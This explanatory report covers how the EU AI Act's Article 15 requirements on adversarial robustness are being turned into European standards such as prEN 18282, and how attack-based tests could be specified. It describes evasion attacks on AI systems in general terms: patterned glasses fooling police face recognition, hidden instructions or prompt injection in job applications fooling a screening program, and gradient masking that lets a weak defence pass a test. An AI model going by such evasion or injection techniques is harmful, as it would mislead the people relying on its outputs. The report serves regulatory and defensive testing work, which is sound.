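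EN 304 223 is a European Standard (EN). ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. National adoption spreads the standard across Europe but does not give it legal effect under the EU AI Act. It would need to be a harmonised standard to have that effect, which means being written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal.

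Nothing in the record suggests that EN 304 223 is a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Its foreword mentions no request from the Commission, and it lists the Act only as an informative reference. The standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue has "None" under "Directives or regulations". The definitions note that Developers can be "AI providers" under the Act, but this only explains how the roles overlap. A provider that follows EN 304 223 may find the work useful when preparing for the Act, but gains no presumption of conformity from it.

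## What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires and what a harmonised standard adds

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient to adversarial examples, among other things. It does not specify a perturbation budget, attack method or pass mark. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to supply the technical detail in harmonised standards.

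An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as identifying people from their faces. It can also be a safety component of a product that is covered by an EU product law listed in Annex I and needs third-party assessment.

Under the amended Act, Article 15 does not apply directly to AI in products covered by Section B of Annex I. These include cars, so the road-sign classifier is a poor example here. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that the laws on those products will incorporate similar requirements later. A clearer example is a camera system that police use to find wanted people in a crowd, which an attacker might try to fool by wearing specially patterned glasses.

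### The five paragraphs

According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the paragraphs work as follows:

1. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.
2. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". This puts no duty on providers, and it does not mention cybersecurity by name.
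3. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.
4. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Providers can achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup system. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
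5. Systems must be resilient to unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

Paragraph 5 requires measures that suit the circumstances and risks. These include detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them, so a system can comply even if some attacks succeed. An officer who checks matches may notice when patterned glasses make the police system mistake the wearer for a wanted person. But if the glasses stop the system from recognising a wanted person, there is no match to check, so the provider needs another defence.

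Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before selling it, to ensure that it meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15 (Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, reproduces the amended Act). Article 15 itself doesn't mention testing in any of its five paragraphs. Under Article 9, providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. A provider that tests with an attack must therefore set a threshold, such as 70% accuracy under that attack, before running it.

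Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. An obvious measure of that level is accuracy under attack, reported with the attack and its settings.

### Robustness or cybersecurity

The Act treats faults and attacks separately, whereas ISO/IEC puts both under robustness. Snow on a camera lens falls under paragraph 4, which uses the word "robustness", and the patterned glasses fall under paragraph 5, which uses "cybersecurity" and names adversarial examples. Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also gives adversarial attacks as an example of cyberattacks on trained models (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

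There is a good reason for the EU's division, because random sampling suits chance faults but not attacks.

ISO/IEC, by contrast, describes adversarial examples as symptoms of "built-in malfunctions". On that view, the glasses reveal a fault inside the system, which paragraph 4 covers regardless of who exploits it. Paragraph 5 is also unclear about some cases. An employee of the company that operates a system may not be an "unauthorised third party" when altering inputs to get a particular result. A careful provider would consider such cases under both paragraphs.

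The division determines which standard has to cover attack-based testing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires the robustness standard to cover paragraph 4 and the cybersecurity standard to cover paragraph 5. CEN and CENELEC could therefore write a complete robustness standard without including any attack algorithms. A provider used to ISO/IEC's terms might follow that standard and assume it covered adversarial examples.

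The Commission asks for coherence among the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity standards. The standards need it because a measure that improves one property can harm another. For example, adversarial training can reduce accuracy.

### From a request to a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard gains its legal effect in several steps:

1. The Commission makes a request. It made the first one, known as M/593, in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. In June 2025 it repealed that request and replaced it with M/613, which reflects the final law.
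2. CEN and CENELEC write the standard in their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers in the committee. They advise on the law but do not vote or take part in the drafting.
3. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the Act and the request. It plans to rely on its own AI Office and Joint Research Centre (JRC) for this.
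4. If the assessment is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity depends on this citation.
5. The European Parliament or a member state can still object. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

In its FAQ on AI standards, the European Commission explains that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which then have to disprove conformity. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

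Suppose a cited cybersecurity standard required at least 50% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with a stated perturbation budget, and a system achieved 55%. An authority would have to presume that the system met the part of paragraph 5 covered by that test. If the authority suspected that gradient masking had inflated the result, it would have to show that the system was not resilient, perhaps by running an adaptive attack that lowered accuracy to 5%. Without a cited standard, the provider would have to show that its measures were appropriate. A weak test could therefore do more harm in a harmonised standard than in a technical report.

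This makes it important to know who chooses the tests. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that the affiliations of the committee's experts and the minutes of its meetings were not public, and that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that it monitors the process and reviews the results, but that the standards organisations decide the technical content. The inquiry led to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

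The finished standards may be easier for the public to access than the ISO/IEC report. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The Commission accepts in its request that people may apply for access to the AI standards under the EU's rules on public documents.

### What the Commission asked for

The request covers ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment. Its section on robustness is two sentences long and calls for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of paragraph 4. The cybersecurity section uses the same wording for paragraph 5 and also requires drafters to take account of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. Neither section mentions an attack method, a norm or a metric.

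The general requirements are more useful to a tester. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" for compliance. Each standard needs an Annex Z that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements. A clause that only refers to another standard cannot count as covering a legal requirement, so CEN and CENELEC could not write "test the system according to ISO/IEC 24029-3" and claim that this line covers adversarial examples.

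The drafters also have to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, especially on cybersecurity and on testing and validation. They could therefore draw on the attack catalogue in ETSI TR 104 066, though it is not named in the request.

The standards must reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as what people in the field accept as good practice, based on consolidated findings. This does not necessarily include the latest experimental research. Testing with FGSM alone would be hard to defend under that definition, but AutoAttack probably qualifies. Adaptive attacks are harder to write into a standard because their results depend on the tester's skill, so "the adaptive attack must fail" would not be a very objective criterion. An auditor could more easily verify a record of the attacks tried.

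CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They also missed the new deadline of 31 August 2025, which came ten weeks after the revised request.

### Why existing international standards are not enough

Much of the international standards work already exists, so the Commission could in theory have cited ISO/IEC standards instead of waiting for new ones. The Commission lets CEN and CENELEC base harmonised standards on ISO or IEC texts, but only if those texts are compatible with the Act's definitions, aims and obligations.

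*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 JRC brief, explains why many international AI standards do not suit the Act. It presents the views of seven specialists, not an official position. Their main objection is that these standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A false match by the police system, for example, might do the operator very little harm but put an innocent person in a cell. A threshold based on harm to the operator could therefore be far too lenient.

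International standards also often deal with how an organisation manages AI, while the Act regulates products. The specialists want standards that cover a product from first design to use after sale. They point out that existing international standards do not address many modern systems, such as generative AI systems.

Another problem is the lack of requirements, because documents that contain only guidance and recommendations cannot provide a presumption of conformity, according to the JRC brief. That excludes the ISO/IEC and ETSI technical reports and NIST AI 100-2 in their present form. But the specialists also warn against a large number of abstract requirements, which would burden providers without telling them what to do.

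The brief accepts that standards may not be able to list every technique or prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It says standards should instead tell providers how to choose metrics and measures, and under what conditions to test. This is a sensible compromise, because a perturbation budget for face images would be meaningless for a system that reads job applications. But it leaves providers with most of the choices that can make a weak test look strong, unless the standard restricts those choices.

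The specialists name model evasion, the Act's other term for adversarial examples, among the cybersecurity threats that need specific coverage. They found that existing work on such threats was mostly guidance. They expect standards to set security objectives mainly for the whole system, because defences for a single component may not be perfectly effective, and to explain how to verify those objectives through testing. The record of broken defences supports this view. The component tests in ETSI TR 104 066 would then be only part of the evidence.

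### A European robustness document without the presumption

The European edition of ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 could easily be mistaken for a harmonised standard. JTC 21, which is also drafting the harmonised standards, prepared it for adoption. CEN approved it on 17 December 2023, seven months after the Commission's first request for standards, which included robustness. It has a European reference number, and Slovenia issued it in May 2024 under the heading "Slovenian standard".

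It still gives no presumption of conformity. The table compares the European edition of the ISO/IEC report with what the Act and the Commission's request call for:

| A harmonised standard under the AI Act | The European edition of the report |
|---|---|
| Refers to the Commission's request | Its foreword mentions no request |
| Contains requirements that a provider can meet | Provides background on methods |
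| Has an Annex Z that links its clauses to the Act | Has annexes only on data perturbation and abstract interpretation, a proof technique |
| Gives the presumption once the Official Journal cites it | The Official Journal has not cited it |

The report gives no presumption of conformity because the Commission has not published its reference. Even a standard full of "shall" clauses gives none until the Commission does so. CEN and CENELEC also could not have linked the report to the final Article 15 in 2023, because the EU did not adopt the Act until June 2024.

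Article 40 gives the presumption of conformity only to harmonised standards. The report would not get it even if it counted as a "European standardisation deliverable", the term for the supporting documents other than standards that the Commission also requested. JTC 21 can still use material from the report when it writes a harmonised standard, as long as the result fits the Act.

### What a provider can do without a cited standard

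The Commission has cited one standard under the AI Act so far. It announced the citation of EN 18286, on quality management, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The other standards were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament briefing, and the Commission does not appear to have cited one for Article 15 by early December.

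Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can comply with the Act without following one. Article 17 requires a provider to have a quality management system, which must explain how the provider will meet any requirements that the harmonised standards it applies do not cover. A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore still has to explain separately how it makes its product resilient to attacks.

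For the police system, the provider could state who might attack it and how, set a threshold, run a strong standard attack and an adaptive one, and keep the results in the technical documentation. It could cite the ISO/IEC, ETSI and NIST documents to justify its methods. These documents would not bind an authority, which could decide that the attacks were too weak or the threshold too low.

Some providers have another route to compliance because the Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter. Under a new paragraph in Article 42, a high-risk system that is also subject to the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils certain conditions in that law. The Omnibus recitals limit this to the requirements covered by the product's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act. A declaration that covers passwords and software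 updates but not evasion should therefore not be enough. This route does not cover robustness under Article 15(4).

Standards are also becoming available for the Cyber Resilience Act. The first was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

Where suitable standards are missing, the Commission can also adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. However, the Omnibus recitals list these among the aids that were late.

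Some of the product laws in Section A of Annex I let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. Until such standards or specifications exist, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor, however good its own tests are.

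### When Article 15 starts to apply

Article 15 does not yet bind any provider. The Digital Omnibus, adopted on 8 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the rules for high-risk systems shortly before the first of them were due to apply. Its recitals give the late standards as one reason and the slow creation of national authorities as another. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* lists the new dates for the article itself:

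| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These dates are fixed, so Article 15 will apply even if the standards are not ready. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first date. If CEN and CENELEC have not finished by then, the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request again.

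The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I. Makers of factory robots will therefore meet similar requirements through machinery law, which the Commission must amend with effect from 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, these manufacturers will be able to rely on the standards cited under the AI Act.

Under a grace period, a provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could therefore launch a program for screening job applicants in November 2027 and still sell it in 2029, even if hidden text in an application easily fooled it. The recitals do not say whether retraining the model on new data would count as a significant design change.

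## How far the European draft standards specify attack-based testing

The European draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, has a clause on adversarial testing, but only the clause's headings are free to read. The companion draft on robustness has no public text. As of early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published either as a finished standard, and the Official Journal has cited neither, so providers cannot yet rely on them for Article 15.

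### Two drafts, one with a new number

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing both standards. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European Standard.

| | Cybersecurity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | prEN 18282 | Part 5 of the EN 18229 series |
| Working group in JTC 21 | WG 5 | WG 4 |
| Paragraph of Article 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Latest recorded step | Public enquiry, from 7 May 2026 | Project opened on 4 August 2026 |
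| Free text | Introduction, scope and most definitions | None |
| Planned publication | 12 January 2027 | No date listed |

The robustness draft is hard to find because its number has changed. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts to help write the draft, describes a single "trustworthiness framework" covering logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 later divided the framework into parts. Part 2 (prEN 18229-2) is called "Accuracy and robustness", and its comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a record from the Serbian standards institute (ISS).

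By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's list of the committee's main projects, gave Part 2 the title "Transparency" and included no part on robustness. In August, JTC 21 opened separate projects for accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5). The German standards body DIN records Part 5 in *AI trustworthiness framework*. A test plan that cites prEN 18229-2 for robustness therefore now refers to a draft on transparency. DIN's record for Part 2 still has the old title, but its summary describes transparency.

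The Serbian record of the old Part 2 mentions "high-level horizontal requirements" (general requirements for all sectors) and a method for adapting them to particular uses. JTC 21 may or may not keep that plan for Part 5. Either way, attack-based tests belong mainly to prEN 18282, because the Act deals with adversarial examples in paragraph 5.

### What prEN 18282 covers

The draft standard prEN 18282 covers only threats specific to AI and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026, free sample). It sorts countermeasures against evasion and four other kinds of threat by whether they prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control an attack.

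An attacker might try to fool the police camera system with patterned glasses. Training the model on pictures of such glasses might prevent some errors, and an alarm for unusual patterns might detect an attempt. Having an officer check each match is a way to respond, repairing the model resolves the problem, and a rule against arresting anyone based on a match alone controls the damage. Accuracy under attack mainly measures prevention, so the alarm needs a separate test that also counts how often ordinary glasses set it off.

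The definitions affect which attacks a tester has to consider. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect legal terms with machine-learning research, and prEN 18282 has to do the same. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that makes the system behave in a significantly different and unwanted way, but it gives no measure of "small". Brightly patterned glasses worn to fool face recognition might not qualify, because they completely change part of the image. They do fit the draft's definition of model evasion, which covers attacks of any size that alter the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider who tested only tiny pixel changes would therefore cover only part of evasion as the draft defines it.

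The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, so instructions hidden in a job application would count as an attack on a screening program.

According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". This answers the Commission's call for objectively verifiable criteria, but someone still has to set the goal. Suppose one provider aims to keep the success rate of attacks with patterned glasses below 5%, and another accepts 40%. If both reach their goals, both systems could meet a criterion of this kind. The draft has a clause on risk acceptance that might narrow the difference. The draft is also meant to feed into the provider's overall risk management, which has a separate draft standard, prEN 18228. German comments on prEN 18228 closed only on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI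 Risk Management* (2026).

### The clause on testing

Clause 11, "Verification and testing requirements", has subclauses on when to test during a system's life and on several kinds of test: poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and combined or red-team testing. The subclause on adversarial testing has four headings:

- general requirements;
- identification of relevant adversarial attacks;
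- test design and execution;
- attacker knowledge assumptions.

The last subclause of clause 11 covers acceptance criteria. Clause 12 then deals with documentation, including records of testing and the instructions for use.

These headings cover more of an attack-based test than ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, which has two sentences on adversarial robustness. But the page numbers suggest that the text is short. The subclause on adversarial testing starts on page 37 and ends on page 38, where confidentiality testing begins. The one on acceptance criteria is on page 39, along with two other subclauses and the start of clause 12. That leaves room for general rules, but probably not for attack budgets, attack settings and pass marks for faces, documents and sensor readings.

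The draft has no normative references, so it does not make the attacks in ETSI's catalogue or the procedures in the ISO draft compulsory by citing them. Any binding detail has to be in the main text or in Annex D, which is normative and lists AI-specific assets to protect. The guidance in Annex A is only informative.

Two principles in the introduction affect how to interpret a test result. One is that the measures cannot guarantee protection against all possible attacks, which is consistent with the fact that a failed attack proves little. The other allows alternative measures where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation.

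### Speeding up the work

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee their committees, adopted measures to finish the AI standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the main ones:

1. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would complete six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see them for final comments before the public enquiry. The announcement does not name the six.
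2. If the enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, the organisations can skip the Formal Vote, normally the last vote by national members. JTC 21 then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

Two weeks earlier, the boards had also stopped registering new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

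According to the law firm CMS, some members of JTC 21 warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, while supporters said they balanced urgency with transparency. The second measure, skipping the vote, could delay improvements to attack-based testing. For example, if a laboratory commented during the enquiry that the clause on test design needs a minimum number of attack steps, and CEN and CENELEC then skipped the vote, that change would have to wait for the second version. In the meantime, the Commission could cite the first. Outsiders also have trouble checking who made such choices, a problem that the European Ombudsman's request for more transparency could help address.

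The enquiry on prEN 18282 began on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*. In Germany the comment period ran from 15 May to 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), while ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 6 July as the closing date in Serbia. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result.

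The quality-management standard EN 18286 gives some idea of how long the remaining steps take. Its enquiry was still a few weeks away in October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that its citation took effect on 14 October. If CEN and CENELEC publish the cybersecurity standard on 12 January 2027 and the Commission again takes three months, the citation would come in mid-April. Providers of systems listed in Annex III would then have about seven and a half months to use the standard before Article 15 applies to them on 2 December 2027.

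The robustness standard has much less time. EN 18286 took just under a year to go from enquiry to citation, so at the same pace Part 5 would have to enter enquiry around the end of 2026. The amended Act sets fixed dates for the start of the high-risk rules, although ETUC reported that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to link the start to the availability of standards and other aids.

### What two laboratories need to agree on

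An objective criterion should lead two competent laboratories to the same verdict on the same system. An attack-based test has at least seven items on which they could differ:

| Item | What could happen if the standard leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Threat model | One laboratory uses the model's gradients, the other only sends queries |
| Perturbation budget | One allows a faint change to every pixel, the other any pattern on a pair of glasses |
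| Attack procedure and effort | One runs seven steps of PGD, the other twenty |
| Sample size | One tests 100 pictures, the other 10,000 |
| Threshold | One counts all errors, the other only correct answers that the attack changed |
| Adaptive attacks | One stops after a standard attack, the other studies the defence first |
| Reporting | Nobody can work out why the verdicts differ |

A norm alone may not be enough to define the budget for the glasses. Suppose a picture of a face has 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in total, and the frame of the glasses covers 800 of them. An L0 budget of 800 would let the attack change any 800 pixels, including scattered ones around the eyes and mouth. That attacker is much stronger than someone wearing glasses. A better budget would allow any colour within the frame and no change outside it. The clause would also have to specify the shape of the frame and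 whether the pattern has to work from several angles.

Small differences in attack effort can change whether a model passes. If the pass mark were 48% accuracy under attack, the defended CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues would pass after seven steps of PGD (50.0%) and fail after twenty (45.8%). The choice of loss can matter even more, so a clause that only says "use PGD" or "use Auto-PGD" is too vague.

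Even with identical attacks, chance can separate the laboratories. Suppose the pass mark is 50% accuracy under a fixed attack, and the system would score 52% on an unlimited supply of pictures, so it deserves to pass. Each laboratory draws its own random sample:

| Pictures per laboratory | Chance that a given laboratory fails the system | Chance that the two verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 43% |
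| 1,000 | 10% | 18% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A stricter rule would pass a system only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above the pass mark. With 1,000 pictures, a system would need a measured accuracy of at least about 53.1%, and one with a true accuracy of 52% would pass only about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 pictures, the required accuracy would fall to about 51%, and the same system would pass about 98% of the time. This rule gives a provider a reason to run a larger test, but it does not correct for a weak attack.

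The results of adaptive attacks depend on the tester's skill, but laboratories could still reach one verdict by pooling their findings. Suppose two laboratories test the same 1,000 pictures, all of which the system gets right without an attack. The first fools it on 480 pictures and the second on 450, with 400 in common. Separately, they would report 52% and 55% accuracy, and both would pass the system if the pass mark were 50%. Together, they fooled it on 480 + 450 − 400 = 530 pictures, so its accuracy under the combined attacks is 47% and it fails. The main drawback is that the laboratories would have to share working attacks and keep them confidential.

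### What each document supplies

In the table, "title only" means that the free sample of prEN 18282 includes a heading for the item but not the text below it. "Not in the free part" means that you would need the paid text to tell whether the document covers the item.

| Item | ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | ETSI TR 104 066 | NIST AI 100-2 | prEN 18282 | Robustness draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Not in the free part | Full or zero knowledge for each attack | Terms for goals, capabilities and knowledge | Title only | No public text |
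| Perturbation budget | Not in the free part | Norms and an example value of ε | None | "Small", with no figure in the free part | No public text |
| Attack procedure and effort | Not in the free part | Descriptions of attacks, no minimum effort | Strong attacks, no minimum effort | Title only | No public text |
| Sample size | Suitable data, no number in the free part | No number | No number | Not in the free part | No public text |
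| Threshold | Tester sets it in advance | Tester sets a goal in advance | None | Title only | No public text |
| Adaptive attacks | Not in the free part | Not in the catalogue | Asks for them | Not in the headings | No public text |
| Reporting | Written test protocol | No template | No template | Title only | No public text |

The three guidance documents complement one another. A laboratory could write its protocol as ISO/IEC suggests, take algorithms from ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, and add an adaptive attack as NIST recommends. It would still have to choose the budget, the sample size and the threshold, and another laboratory could choose differently.

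prEN 18282 has headings for four of the seven items. The subclause on attacker knowledge might require white-box testing, or it might only require the provider to record its assumptions. The second version would make it easier to understand why two verdicts differ but would not prevent the difference. DIN sells the draft from €149.80, so any laboratory that wants to know can buy it, although the final text may be different.

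### Naming the attack in the standard

A standard could name an attack and fix all its settings, for instance AutoAttack with a stated budget on 10,000 images and a pass mark of 50%. Laboratories would then nearly always agree on the result, and a provider would know in advance what it had to achieve.

Smaller companies might benefit most from standards that name specific attack tools. A start-up without a specialist in adversarial attacks can run a named tool, but would find it much harder to defend its own choice of attack before an authority. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, among them Mistral and Helsing, and call harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance.

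A procedure can also specify which parts of a system a laboratory must attack, rather than which algorithm it must use. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT security, evaluates products against published profiles of requirements. Speakers at ICCC, the scheme's conference, proposed a profile for machine-learning systems based on the assets in prEN 18282. Evaluators would look for vulnerabilities and run penetration tests on those assets, rather than concentrate on exploiting the model. This would cover weaknesses that gradient attacks miss, but how well it tested the model would depend on the evaluator.

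The main objection to naming a specific attack in a standard is that developers would design their systems to withstand that attack in particular. A system with a defence that masks gradients might pass the test and, under a cited standard, gain the presumption of conformity. Publishing the test procedure makes this easier, although providers must know the procedure to follow it.

A named attack can also become outdated while the committee is still drafting the standard. The proposal behind prEN 18282, which the British standards body BSI published, relied partly on a May 2022 draft of the Commission's request. An attack chosen then would be more than four years old by January 2027. This is a much bigger problem for language models and agents, where attack methods change faster, than for image classifiers. AutoAttack dates from 2020 and was still the standard tool for image classifiers in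 September 2026.

No single attack budget suits every high-risk system. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which part of the system's performance should stay stable, what disturbances the system must withstand, and where people use it.

### Leaving the method to the provider

The alternative is to require a process in which the provider identifies likely attackers, chooses suitable attacks, sets a threshold, runs the tests and justifies each decision in writing. The headings of prEN 18282 fit this approach, as does its principle that techniques are still developing and are more mature for some kinds of system than others. The JRC brief also leans towards this approach.

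A process requirement can cover every sector without new attack lists each year. It also uses what the provider knows. For example, the maker of the police system may know that its cameras point down from a height, which affects what patterned glasses can do, and a general standard would probably never include that detail.

But a provider can follow the whole process and still choose a weak test. The exception for techniques that are not reasonably attainable might make this easier. A small company could argue that it cannot afford an adaptive attack and document twenty steps of PGD as its alternative. The freely available part of prEN 18282 does not explain how to judge what is attainable, so one auditor might accept the argument and another reject it.

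*Lost in Vagueness* criticises the planned standards for lacking detail. According to the paper, the Commission recognises in its request that providers need at least a range of technical options to assess and apply, but the planned standards, which aim to cover all sectors, do not yet offer one. The paper dates from November 2025, before prEN 18282 went to enquiry, but the few pages the draft gives to testing suggest that the criticism still applies.

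The paper proposes several layers of standards instead. For attack-based testing, the general layer could list what every report must include and require laboratories to combine their successful attacks. A layer for a particular kind of data or use could set the budget, the sample size and a minimum attack. The provider would then add attacks designed for its own defences. JTC 21 already has a draft for one technology, prEN 18281 on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems.

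A layered standard would address most of the objections to both approaches. The minimum attack would let an auditor reject a very weak test without a long argument, and the provider's own attacks could find weaknesses that the minimum attack misses. Writing the layers would take time, however, and the committee has not yet finished even the general one.

### Interim guidance from Spain

Until the standards are ready, providers can use national guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published guides to the Act's requirements. It wrote them with companies and experts in Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out compliance with official support. The cybersecurity guide, AESIA (2025), last revised on 10 December 2025, is not legally binding and contains recommendations "pending the approval of the harmonised implementing standards".

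AESIA takes the process approach:

1. Identify the system's assets and the people or organisations involved with it.
2. Work out how they relate to each other.
3. Identify the vulnerabilities of each asset.
4. Choose security controls and put them in place.
5. Review regularly whether the controls work.

Its two running examples are a system that decides on applications for aid and one that records attendance at work. If the attendance system recognised faces, its assets would include the model and the camera, and an employee might attack it by holding up a photograph of an absent colleague. The provider could add a check that the face belongs to a live person. In the fifth step, the provider should attack that check as well as the face recogniser.

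AESIA describes evasion as an attempt to make a deployed system give wrong predictions, in general or in specific cases. It wants providers to plan countermeasures during design and training, and to build in ways to detect attacks during use. It also warns that attackers can prepare evasion attacks using an extracted copy of the model, so a threat model that assumes attackers can only query the system may be too weak.

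The guide has about nine pages on protection against adversarial attacks, as well as a self-assessment questionnaire. It uses "adversarial attacks" to include data poisoning, model theft and denial of service. prEN 18282 puts the term beside "model evasion" and covers poisoning under separate headings. A provider that reports it "tested against adversarial attacks" should therefore list the attacks it used.

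AESIA says its list of threats is not exhaustive and plans regular updates as the standards develop. An update is already due in its companion guide on robustness, where AESIA names prEN 18229-2 as the future reference for accuracy and robustness.
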